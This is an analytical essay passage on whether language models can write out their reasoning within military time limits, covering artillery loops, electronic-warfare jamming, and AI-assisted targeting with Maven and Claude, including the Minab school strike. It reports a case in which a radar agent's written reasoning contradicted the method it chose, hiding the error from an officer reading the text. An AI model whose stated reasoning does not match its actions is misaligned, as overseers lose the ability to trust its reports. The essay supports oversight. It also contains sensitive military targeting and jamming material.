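Some artillery officers already ask language models to explain their recommendations. *Designing AI Integration* (2026), published in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin, describes a group that set up Anthropic's Claude for staff work with documents and spreadsheets. The group instructed Claude to give reasons when it recommends a better method, and to stop and ask when information is missing or contradictory. That is sensible in planning, but in a three-minute loop, waiting for a busy officer to answer one question could take longer than the whole chain of reasoning.

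### Twenty seconds as a share of the loop

The cost of written reasoning depends on the length of the loop it joins. These are the shares for 20 seconds of reasoning and for the 2 seconds that the same text takes on faster hardware:

| Loop | 20 s of reasoning | 2 s of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (Russian average without a drone) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 6 minutes (towed Bohdana) | 6% | 0.6% |
| 3 minutes (best Russian loops) | 11% | 1% |
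| 1 minute | 33% | 3% |
| 20 seconds (2020 experiments) | 100% | 10% |

The Bohdana and 2020 figures measure the time until the gun fires, while RUSI's three minutes also includes the shell's flight. If 75 of those 180 seconds are flight, 105 seconds remain for people and machines, and 20 seconds of reasoning takes 19% of that. At 25 km, a one-minute loop is possible only if flight time is excluded, so a buyer who is told that a system has "a one-minute loop" should ask whether that includes the shell's flight.

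### When people set the pace

In a US division, a fire mission passes through several staff cells. Breaking Defense (2025) describes one that manages the airspace and chooses the kind of weapon, a second that picks the artillery unit with the best position and the most ammunition, and a third that sends the mission to the guns. The Lieber Institute identifies checking the data and avoiding conflicts with other forces as the main limits on speed. Clearing the airspace takes much longer when staff update the records by hand.

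Suppose a counter-battery loop takes six minutes, four of them for airspace clearance. Cutting the written reasoning from 20 seconds to 2 would save 18 seconds, while cutting clearance time by a quarter would save a minute. The army would gain more from better airspace software than from dropping its reasoning requirement.

Written reasoning may add no delay if the model does it while staff clear the airspace. If clearance takes 90 seconds and the model writes for 20 of them, the mission is still ready after 90 seconds. The model can use that time for questions such as whether a patrol is near the target, but clearance cannot begin until the firing unit is chosen, because the shells' path depends on where the unit is. Conventional software could choose the unit immediately, and the model could then look for reasons to object during clearance.

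The overlap also disappears if the approving officer must read the full text first, because reading it takes six minutes, twice as long as the fastest loops.

In Ukraine, crews often wait much longer for enemy drones to leave. The Grad crew stays under the trees until none are overhead, which takes 15 minutes on a lucky day and sometimes hours. Twenty seconds of reasoning would make no difference to such a mission.

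### Checks prepared before any firing

A staff can do much of the checking before the enemy fires its first shell. According to the second part of the Lieber Institute's article, the US military's law of war manual lists checking possible target locations against no-strike lists among the precautions before an attack. The manual allows for fewer precautions when time is short, but early preparation lets a crew take precautions that a three-minute loop would otherwise rule out.

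For example, a staff could divide a 20 by 20 km area into 40,000 squares, each 100 metres across, and use software to mark those near a hospital, school or other protected site. If 2% of the squares were marked, a model writing 20 chains of reasoning at once could assess all 800 in about 13 minutes and list which ammunition, if any, would be acceptable in each. Officers and lawyers would need 80 hours to read the results at six minutes each, so ten of them could finish in one working day. When a radar later reported a gun in one of those squares, software could retrieve the reviewed answer in a fraction of a second.

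The answers go out of date. Families may shelter in a building that was empty last week, and friendly patrols move by the hour, so their positions need a live check. The Lieber Institute recommends that units verify the data on a schedule, name the people responsible for it and set the level of approval for changes to a no-strike list. Without that upkeep, a wrong entry would affect every mission in its square.

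Preparation can also make officers less careful. According to the article, the legal risk is greatest when a commander accepts a recommendation because the weighing of civilian harm against military gain seems already settled. It also argues that soldiers must be able to edit the fire commands a system produces, since otherwise the system is in effect making the decision. A safer design would let the prepared answers block a mission or send it to an officer, but never approve one.

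## Electronic warfare: from microsecond jamming to weekly reprogramming

Electronic warfare is the contest over the use of radio and radar. Armed forces listen for enemy signals to identify and locate transmitters, and they jam enemy receivers by sending signals that drown out or deceive them. They also protect their own radios and radars, for example by changing frequency when jammed. A single flight can involve all three. An aircraft's receiver picks up a missile battery's radar, software identifies the radar from a library of known signals, and the jammer sends signals to hide the aircraft while the crew keep talking to their base.

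Most counter-battery loops last minutes, but deadlines in electronic warfare range from millionths of a second to weeks. If a buyer set the same reasoning requirement for every electronic warfare system, some could never meet it, while others could do so easily. The table shows how many tokens a model could write in the time available for four kinds of decision. The three-hour figure is a US Air Force goal, and the other times are illustrative.

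| Decision | Time available | Tokens at 100 per second | Tokens at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting to a radar pulse | 100 microseconds | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Choosing a jamming technique during an encounter | 1 second | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sharing out frequencies among friendly forces | 5 minutes | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Updating the library of known signals | 3 hours | 1.1 million | 11 million |

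### Reacting to a pulse

A pulse radar measures distance by timing its echoes. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, and the signal has to go out and back, so each microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 metres. A jammer that answers a pulse with a false echo therefore has to respond within microseconds, or the false echo will appear in the wrong place.

In *RF-GPT*, Zou, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the writing speed of a language model that reads pictures of radio signals. On an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor, the version with 3 billion parameters took 3.07 milliseconds per token and the version with 7 billion took 4.79. If a jammer waited for one token from the smaller model before sending a false echo, the echo would appear about 460 km too far away. During that wait, a radar sending 1,000 pulses a second would have sent three more.

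Faster chips will not close this gap soon. Writing one token in 10 microseconds requires a speed of 100,000 tokens per second in a single session, about a hundred times the fastest speeds suppliers now report. Decision models are also too slow, since even one that answers in 0.06 seconds misses 60 pulses.

The number of pulses also rules out written reasoning about each one. If a receiver picks up 100 radars that each send 1,000 pulses a second, and a model writes for 20 seconds about every pulse, Little's law gives two million chains of reasoning in progress at once. But conventional software first sorts the pulses by the radar that sent them. If the model then writes only about unfamiliar radars, and one appears every ten seconds, it has two chains in progress on average.

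### Programs that learn to jam and to avoid jamming

Traditional jammers use software to identify a radar, look up the jamming technique that engineers prepared for it, and transmit. BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) explains that such systems adapt slowly to new threats because they rely on a database. According to DARPA, the US military's research agency, these databases lose their value as radars become programmable and change their signals.

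DARPA set up the Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme to generate countermeasures against unfamiliar radars automatically during an encounter. A sister programme, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, applied the same approach to radio communications. A DARPA manager quoted by AFCEA, an association for military electronics, said these systems would observe a threat, characterise it and devise a countermeasure in real time.

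A later programme, PROWESS, worked on the hardware. Signals can change within nanoseconds (billionths of a second), but the reprogrammable chips in a receiver take milliseconds to load a new design (DARPA, 2022). PROWESS aims to build processors that reconfigure themselves within 50 nanoseconds. About 61,000 such reconfigurations would fit into the time the smaller RF-GPT model takes to write one token.

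Much of the recent research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a score. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transmitter and receiver to avoid a jammer that listens for transmissions and changes its own tactics. In one version, the program stores a value for each action in each situation and updates it after every attempt. In simplified form:

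new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose a radio's program assigns a value of 0.60 to staying on its channel and 0.57 to moving to another, so the radio stays. The jammer blocks the transmission, so the reward is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of staying falls to 0.54, and the radio moves. The full rule also includes expected future rewards. Comparing two stored numbers takes far less than a microsecond on suitable hardware. When there are too many situations to list, a small neural network estimates the values instead. Sagduyu and colleagues found that both methods adapted quickly and kept data rates high as the jamming changed.

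Radars can use similar methods. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025) describes a system that recognises three types of jamming and then chooses the radar's next signal. None of these methods produces written reasoning.

### Choosing a technique during an encounter

A jammer can keep transmitting with one technique while software looks for a better one, so the software may have a second or more to choose. But an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 5 km during 20 seconds of reasoning, and its crew would rarely want to wait that long while an enemy radar is tracking them.

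Ahmad, Zaman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Model enabled Autonomous agent for Language-Conditioned Cognitive Radar*, tested written reasoning on a related task, protecting a radar from jamming. A person types a command, such as tracking a target in one direction while a jammer transmits from another. A small language model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, chooses a signal-processing method, and conventional software does the arithmetic. The model's instructions require at least one sentence of reasoning before each use of a tool. Ahmad and colleagues ran 180 trials on synthetic data and also tested versions with parts removed:

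| Controller | Chose a suitable method | Completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that match keywords | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Language model without radar instructions | 67.8% | 52.8% |
| Language model without tools | 96.1% | 52.2% |
| Full system | 91.1% | 86.1% |

The full system took between 9.0 and 13.5 seconds on a desktop workstation, and the tools accounted for less than half a second of that. This is too slow for a decision that must be made within a second, but it may suit an operator who is setting up a radar for the next few minutes. Once the model has chosen a method, conventional software can apply it to every incoming pulse without running the model again.

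In 8 of the 25 failed trials, the model wrote that a certain method needs plenty of data, and then chose that method when it had very little. An officer overseeing the system by reading only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong with it. Software could have caught the error by comparing the chosen method with the amount of data before the radar used it. A requirement that such a system write out its reasoning should therefore include a check that the action follows from the text.

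Other researchers have asked language models to propose jamming strategies, but the scores they report are little evidence of whether the strategies would work. In *MERLIN*, Shen, She and colleagues (2026) built EM-Bench, a benchmark with ten tasks on recognising signals and four on writing strategies for jamming or resisting it. They describe the model as an assistant in devising strategies. In *LEMMO*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model and scored its strategies by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer. The new model averaged 47.6 out of 100, and four general-purpose models averaged between 0.9 and 8.5.

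The measure, called ROUGE-L, counts words that appear in the same order in both texts. If the reference is "switch to a higher frequency band", the opposite advice, "switch to a lower frequency band", scores 83, while "move up out of the jammed band", which is good advice, scores 15. So the general models may have given bad advice, or good advice in different words. Ahmad and colleagues' test is more informative because it also checked the numerical results of each choice.

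The recognition scores are easier to interpret, because each question has one right answer among five options. LEMMO averaged 59.3%, scoring 83.7% on types of communications jamming and 73.7% on radar jamming, but only 36.0% on how a signal carries its data. The general-purpose models averaged between 7% and 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing, perhaps because "Unable to answer" was one of the options. An ordinary language model used for this job could produce fluent reasoning about a signal it had misidentified.

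In *PReD*, Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on four pictures of each signal. It reached 72.0% on a similar question about how signals carry data, and 66.0% on signals from a different collection. For some open questions, they instructed the model to give only the result, so those answers contain no reasoning. By contrast, *Seeing Radio* (2026) trained a model to explain its answers in words.

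Short answers can fit into an encounter if the hardware is good enough. RF-GPT's smaller version took 293 milliseconds to produce a 64-token answer, or about 48 words. Writing took about 196 of those milliseconds, and reading the signal and the question presumably took most of the rest. However, an aircraft would need to carry comparable hardware or send its signals elsewhere for processing while an enemy was trying to jam the link.

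Recording a signal also takes time. Li and colleagues asked LEMMO the same questions about recordings of different lengths, and its score on facts such as signal type rose from 42 to 68 as the recordings grew from about 4,000 samples to 4 million. At 100 million samples per second, the short recording takes 40 microseconds and the long one 40 milliseconds. If there is a second to decide, a longer recording may improve the answer more than the same time spent on written reasoning.

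### Sharing out frequencies

Friendly radios, radars and jammers can interfere with one another, so a headquarters has to plan who may use which frequencies. Staff can prepare most of this plan before an operation, but they usually have only minutes to make changes once it is under way. *Embodied Intelligent Spectrum Management* (2026) notes that spectrum management in general still relies mainly on fixed allocations, expert knowledge and rules written in advance.

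The number of possible plans grows very quickly. If 100 radios can each use any of 20 channels, there are 20¹⁰⁰ plans, a number with 131 digits. Software cannot try them all, so it searches for a good plan and may miss the best one.

Yang, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *LLM-Driven Large-Scale Spectrum Access*, trained a language model for such large networks and tested it in simulation under strict time limits. A full description of the network would be too long for the model, so their software summarises it and adds details only for the most critical constraints. In the version that coped best as networks grew, the model writes program code, and its training uses the results of running that code. This suits a requirement for written reasoning because a person can review the program before using it, as with instructions that a slow model writes in advance for a fast one. The program can then run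 many times without the model writing anything more.

When a frequency change must be made within five minutes, 20 seconds of reasoning takes up about 7% of the time. An officer cannot read the full text in five minutes, so a one-page summary, or a plan the officer can check for conflicts on a map, would be more useful.

*AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) describes how automation sped up threat warnings to US Air Force special operations crews in the Iran war, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. The warnings came from Top Secret intelligence, and people took 20 to 30 minutes to get them to a cockpit. A small team used AI tools to convert the information to a lower classification and deliver it in two to three seconds, with people supervising the process instead of handling every step. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command told a Senate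 committee that the tool had saved many aircraft.

Adding 20 seconds of written reasoning to a three-second process would make it take nearly eight times as long, but it would still be 50 to 80 times faster than the manual process. The delay could matter to a crew about to fly into range of a missile battery, but it would not matter if the battery were an hour's flight away. In that case, the written reasoning could help a supervisor check whether the tool had released a secret or dropped an important detail.

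### Updating the signal library

Mission data files hold the information an aircraft uses to recognise signals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* calls these files the brains of modern warplanes because they help them distinguish friend from foe. If an enemy introduces a new radar signal, specialists have to update the files.

Air Combat Command, the Air Force headquarters responsible for most US fighters, describes four steps: staff detect the new signal, analyse what it means for aircraft and crews, reprogram the files and send them out. During the Cold War this could take weeks or months, because the signal had to go to a laboratory and the fix had to come back to the field, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). The process now needs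 to happen in days or even hours.

The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing does this work for the US Air Force. *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (Losey, 2024) reports that the wing's commander had once called a three-hour update a "moonshot" but now thought it within reach. The next commander wanted fixes to reach operational forces in less than three hours (DefenseScoop, 2024). The wing's speed depends on the equipment. Some older systems use decades-old electronics and need extensive custom work, according to another Breaking Defense article. DefenseScoop also reports that the wing simulated 24 hours of combat reprogramming for the first time in an exercise called Rapid Raven 24-1.

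The argument that written reasoning is too slow is very weak when the deadline is three hours away. Reasoning for 20 seconds takes 0.2% of that time, and an officer who then spends six minutes reading the full text uses another 3%. Even 20 minutes of reasoning would take only about 11%.

Careful reasoning could also prevent the most harm here, because one mistake spreads to every aircraft that loads the file. In a hypothetical case, if 200 aircraft load a faulty entry and each meets the signal 50 times a day, the fault can produce 10,000 wrong identifications a day. Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as a missile, which the Tornado met in 2003, were an error of this kind. A language model could compare a proposed entry with known friendly and civilian signals and write down any conflicts. Conventional software could then run the entry against recordings of those signals and count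 the false matches.

Language models have begun to help with the evidence for such work. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a model that runs without an outside network and helps analysts identify radars in reconnaissance images. The model finds and explains the relevant passages in a doctrine manual. Analysts can check the source and make the final identification themselves.

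The 350th's commander has been looking for automation tools but told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "I'm not sold yet." Breaking Defense reports that the wing has nevertheless halved the time it takes to make some updates to the signals its systems transmit. The wing tests how much these signals disrupt their targets and refines the signals before deciding whether to field them. If such tests take hours, speeding them up will save far more time than leaving out written reasoning.

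### Accountability without written reasoning

A jammer that responds in microseconds has no time to generate a written explanation before each response, but people can set limits on it in advance. They can write out their reasons for the limits and test the limits before the system applies them at full speed.

*Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) shows how such a limit can work. The paper's program switches a radio between channels while a jammer tries to predict the next one. Before each time slot, the program sets the probability of using each channel. A safety step then calculates the risk that the jammer will hit the transmission. If the risk is over a set budget, the step makes the smallest change to the probabilities that brings the risk within budget.

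Suppose the jammer has a 0.5 chance of hitting channel A and a 0.1 chance of hitting channel B, and the program would use A 90% of the time. The risk is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. With a budget of 0.30, the safety step cuts the use of A to 50%, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. An officer can set the budget days earlier and write down why. Chen and Zhou prove that the step keeps to the budget, but they prove their estimates valid only for a jammer that cannot anticipate the current choice.

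A limit can also protect bystanders. *Cognitive Non-Coherent Jamming Techniques for Frequency Selective Attacks* (2025) presents jamming signals with gaps at the frequencies friendly radios are using. But the system can leave gaps only for radios it detects. A list of frequencies it must never jam, such as those for distress calls, would protect them even when the system detects no one using them.

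Logs let investigators check whether the system kept to its limits. A useful log would record the signals received, the action taken, the time, the limits in force and the exact version of the software. The version matters most for a system that keeps learning, because its stored values may have changed by the time anyone investigates. An investigator can then replay the event and confirm that the same inputs lead to the same action.

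Complete logs can be very large. A receiver that records 100 million samples per second at four bytes per sample produces 1.44 terabytes an hour. A designer may keep only short recordings around each action, plus a summary of the rest, but an investigator then cannot recover a weak friendly signal that is missing from the summary.

Researchers can also try to explain a learned system from the outside. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) did this for a program that divides a radar's time between tracking known targets and searching for new ones. It fitted a simpler model to the program's behaviour, and the two divided the time similarly. For example, both gave more tracking time to a distant target, which is sensible because distant targets are harder to measure. But the match does not prove that this is why the program did so. The simpler model is an approximation and may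 be least reliable in the unusual situations investigators care about most.

A replay shows what the system did and can show what it would have done with different inputs, but it cannot show how the enemy would have responded to a different action. It therefore cannot establish whether holding back would have led to the loss of an aircraft. If two radars produce the same signal, the log also cannot show who sent it. Asking a language model follow-up questions does not fill these gaps, because the model would have to infer the answers from the same log.

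The written case for a limit records only what officers considered when they set it, so the limit may allow an event they did not foresee. If a jammer stays within every approved limit and still cuts off an ambulance's radio, the log will show that it followed its rules. Investigators will have to ask the people who wrote those rules why they did not account for that radio.

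## Dynamic targeting: the Maven system in the 2026 Iran war

Staff prepare air strike schedules in advance, as they do frequency plans, and often have to change them in a hurry. American planners need 72 hours to prepare each day's flights, according to the Georgetown University study *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Dynamic targeting means striking targets that staff find, or that change, after the day's plan is set, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel at noon. The US military calls planned targets, such as a factory that has been on a target list for years, deliberate targets.

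Whether a target counts as dynamic depends on when staff find it and how long planning takes, so even a bunker can be a dynamic target if they find it late. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools could greatly shorten the 72-hour planning process. Some targets that crews now attack at short notice could then go into the plan.

### What Maven does along the kill chain

The main American software for this work is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes help at every step of the kill chain:

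1. **Find.** Image-recognition models search live satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
2. **Confirm and track.** Maven puts radar, intercepted signals and written reports on one map, and analysts accept or reject the labels. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM) drew on 179 sources of data.
3. **Choose a weapon.** Maven ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel.
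4. **Strike.** An officer can send the order from the same screen.
5. **Assess.** Staff watch the result through drones and satellites.

The language model inside Maven has been Anthropic's Claude. Claude scans and summarises documents, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). A former Maven official quoted by CSIS said language models can also suggest courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a larger role, in which commanders use Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. No public account gives Claude's response time in Maven or states whether it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

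A different model may do this work in the future. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

Officers still approve each strike, but they do less of the work that leads up to it. The reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote *Project Maven*, a book on the programme's history, described a decision process with six points at which a person used to act (interview in Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). By 2023 or 2024, she said, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor.

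### The pace of strikes

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. But the Jerusalem Post lists CENTCOM's running totals as 900 targets after one day, 1,200 after two and 1,700 after three. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* reports that the total passed 5,000 in the first 10 days. The pace then settled at 300 to 500 a day. Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

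Manson's book gives a much higher figure. According to AI Directory, a website that summarises the book, Maven raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to about 5,000 in some cases. CSIS quotes a claim from the same book by an unnamed official, who said that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. Multiplying 100 by 10 and then by 5 gives 5,000, so the figure looks like an estimate of how many targets a staff could process. The busiest day in Iran reached only about a fifth of it.

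None of these totals separates planned strikes from dynamic ones. The first day's strikes were probably mostly planned, since CSIS notes that US forces were working through CENTCOM's long-standing target list. The White House total also includes 1,450 industrial targets, which are fixed sites. Missile launchers are mobile, and Long War Journal's *US and Israel race to defeat Iranian missiles and drones* describes the need to destroy them before they could fire. CSIS thinks the pace later slowed partly because the original list was running out and staff need time to identify and check new targets.

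*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. This does not mean that AI found each target. For a factory that analysts had listed years earlier, Maven may have done little more than choose the aircraft and send the order.

### Computing power and readers

Little's law gives the computing power a reasoning requirement would need at these rates. The table assumes that writing the reasoning for each target takes 20 seconds and that reading all of it takes an officer six minutes. The last row is a hypothetical headquarters that makes 1,000 targeting decisions every hour, day and night.

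| Rate | Chains in progress, on average | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 a day | 0.12 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 a day | 0.23 | 100 hours |
| 5,000 a day | 1.2 | 500 hours |
| 1,000 an hour | 5.6 | 2,400 hours |

Even the last row needs fewer than six chains at once, which a single server could probably handle. The real load would be higher, because staff also examine targets they reject. If they examined ten targets for every one they struck, 5,000 strikes a day would need about 12 chains. Requests also bunch together. If 100 possible launchers appeared within five minutes, the system would have about seven chains in progress. Computing power is not a good reason to drop the requirement in either case.

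People to read the reasoning are much scarcer. Reading it for 5,000 targets a day would take 63 officers working eight-hour shifts, a large number for a staff that has adopted Maven to reduce the number of people it needs. In exercises, about 20 people at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

A staff of 20 each working 12 hours a day would have 240 hours in total. For 1,000 targets, that is about 14 minutes of human attention per target, enough to read the reasoning and do some other work. For 5,000 targets, it is less than three minutes each, or half the time it takes to read the reasoning. CENTCOM presumably has many more people than this, but the same calculation applies to a staff of any size. A buyer who wants officers to read the reasoning has to know how many officers are available before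 deciding how many targets a day the system should handle.

### Where the minutes go

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that targeting staff once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. They then had to check for civilians nearby, take legal advice, get approval and wait for an aircraft to arrive.

The Pentagon has not published how long each of these steps took in Iran, so the table uses invented times for a strike on a launcher. In the first case, the aircraft is 150 km away and flies at 250 metres per second. In the second, it is already close by. In the third, it is also close by, and software has reduced all the staff work to 30 seconds.

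| Step | Distant aircraft | Nearby aircraft | Nearby aircraft, fast staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and confirm | 5 min | 5 min | 10 s |
| Check for civilians and legal limits | 4 min | 4 min | 10 s |
| Approve | 2 min | 2 min | 10 s |
| Fly to the target | 10 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| **Total** | **21 min** | **12 min** | **90 s** |
| **Added by 20 s of reasoning** | **1.6%** | **2.8%** | **22%** |

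Reasoning takes up a larger share of the total time as the other steps get faster. In the third case, an impatient commander would have some reason to see the model as the bottleneck. But 10 seconds is barely enough time for a legal check. On hardware that generates text ten times faster, the same reasoning would also add only 2% to the time.

The delay also grows with the number of requests. If the staff's software called the model ten times in a row, with 20 seconds of reasoning each time, the delay would be 200 seconds. That would add 16% to the first case and more than triple the third. A contract that sets a reasoning budget for each request should therefore also limit the total for each target.

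When the aircraft is ten minutes away, the model can write during the flight, and the crew can hold fire if they doubt the strike after reading the text. For planned strikes, the 20-second delay is trivial because it is less than 0.01% of the 72-hour planning cycle.

A 2019 strike shows what is at stake without such a margin. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, who were farm labourers on their way home according to the survivor, Barakat, who lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

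Image recognition labels an object without giving reasons. A language model could have written out the evidence linking the vehicle to the raid, and the commander might have noticed that there was little beyond its being nearby. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 280 metres in the 20 seconds the model would have needed. If this one had been carrying a bomb towards the troops, it would have almost reached them by then.

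### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including more than 120 children, while Iranian state media report 182. Amnesty's evidence indicates that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

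The reported cause is outdated intelligence. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings of a military investigation told CNN that CENTCOM had created the target coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains why the error lasted so long. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its record. The images they used were seven years old.

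The site also passed through later checks. Albergotti's sources said it would have been a deliberate target on a list that military lawyers review, and that people would have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Recent satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older pictures would have had little reason to doubt the target. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

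AI's role in the strike is still disputed. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the list, and officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Klare, however, writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Both accounts could be partly right, since Maven may have recommended a site that analysts had entered years earlier, but that would not show that the language model was involved.

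The official findings could settle the matter, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. Investigators had submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, a California television station. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold them until after the November elections.

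### What written reasoning could have exposed

Before the war, CENTCOM would have had time to get a language model to write out the case for and against each target on its list. At 20 seconds per target, a server running 20 reasoning chains at once would have finished 1,000 targets in about 17 minutes. Officers would have needed 100 hours in total to read everything, so 13 of them could have done it in one working day.

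The most likely benefit of the text is that it would have shown how old the evidence was. A reviewer who read "the newest image of this building is seven years old" would have known to ask for a newer one. But the model could have written that sentence only if the record included the image's date, and in that case simpler software could have flagged the problem. A rule that blocks any target without a recent image needs no language model and runs in a fraction of a second.

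The analyst's note would have been harder for a model to find, because the model would have needed access to the tool in which the analyst wrote it. With only the official database, it would have known no more about the school than the reviewers did. It might have written a fluent argument for striking a naval base, just as a model in the Patriot battery of 2003 could have argued for shooting at the Tornado. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco identify a similar obstacle in two other military tasks, where much of the data is in slides and spreadsheets that only individual units hold.

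A model with access to public information could have done more. According to Albergotti, even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Matching Persian addresses to buildings on a military map for a thousand sites is tedious for people but quite suitable for a language model. The written reasoning would be useful in itself, because a reviewer would need to know which listing the model had found and why it matched that listing to this building.

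None of this would have helped if officers had ignored the result. According to CNN's sources, officials bypassed existing warnings, and they could have ignored the written reasoning too. For the reasoning to protect the school, CENTCOM would also have needed a rule that a serious doubt takes a site off the list until someone resolves it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. The list was compiled over decades, and checking it would take 17 minutes of computing and a day of reading, so it would be hard to call the check infeasible.

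### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a successor of sorts to this way of working. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are the named contractors, and the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. According to the release, the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves, and commanders make every decision.

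The Pentagon has published almost nothing about what records the system keeps. The release promises rigorous testing, oversight and accountability, but does not mention whether the agents write out their reasoning, whether the system stores it, or who can read it. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Illia Pashkov, who runs SINT Labs, warns of a confident agent running without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". A defence official outside the programme told the same outlet that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

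Manson told Hendrix that people had argued systems like Maven could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data, which lets an investigator trace how it was used. For a strike like Minab, the tags could show that the system had used an image from 2019, but not whether a model had detected the date or given it any weight. An inquiry would need the model's written reasoning to find that out, and even that might be incomplete.

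Whether "within seconds" leaves time for reasoning depends on whether the model starts before or after the commander's request. Suppose it starts after the request and has five seconds, with one second for waiting and reading and 50 tokens for the answer. A model that writes 100 tokens per second then has time for 350 tokens of reasoning, or about 260 words. At 1,000 tokens per second, it has time for 3,950 tokens. But agents that scan all the time could do most of their reasoning before the request. An option that appears within two seconds could then be based on ten minutes of written reasoning, provided that the facts have not changed in the meantime.

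Giving the agents very little time to write would also limit what they can work out, as the argument from serial depth implies. Defense One cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who warns that a language model will make things up when a task needs more computation than its tokens allow. Options from agents with little time to write therefore deserve the most suspicion when the problem is complicated.

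### Using the speed to gain time

The military case for speed is strongest against targets that are about to do harm. If a launcher will fire at a city in 10 minutes, a careful decision that takes 15 comes too late to stop it. Speed can also stop an enemy from recovering, if forces find and strike targets faster than the enemy can repair or replace them. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, went further and said that a system that cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete, according to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026).

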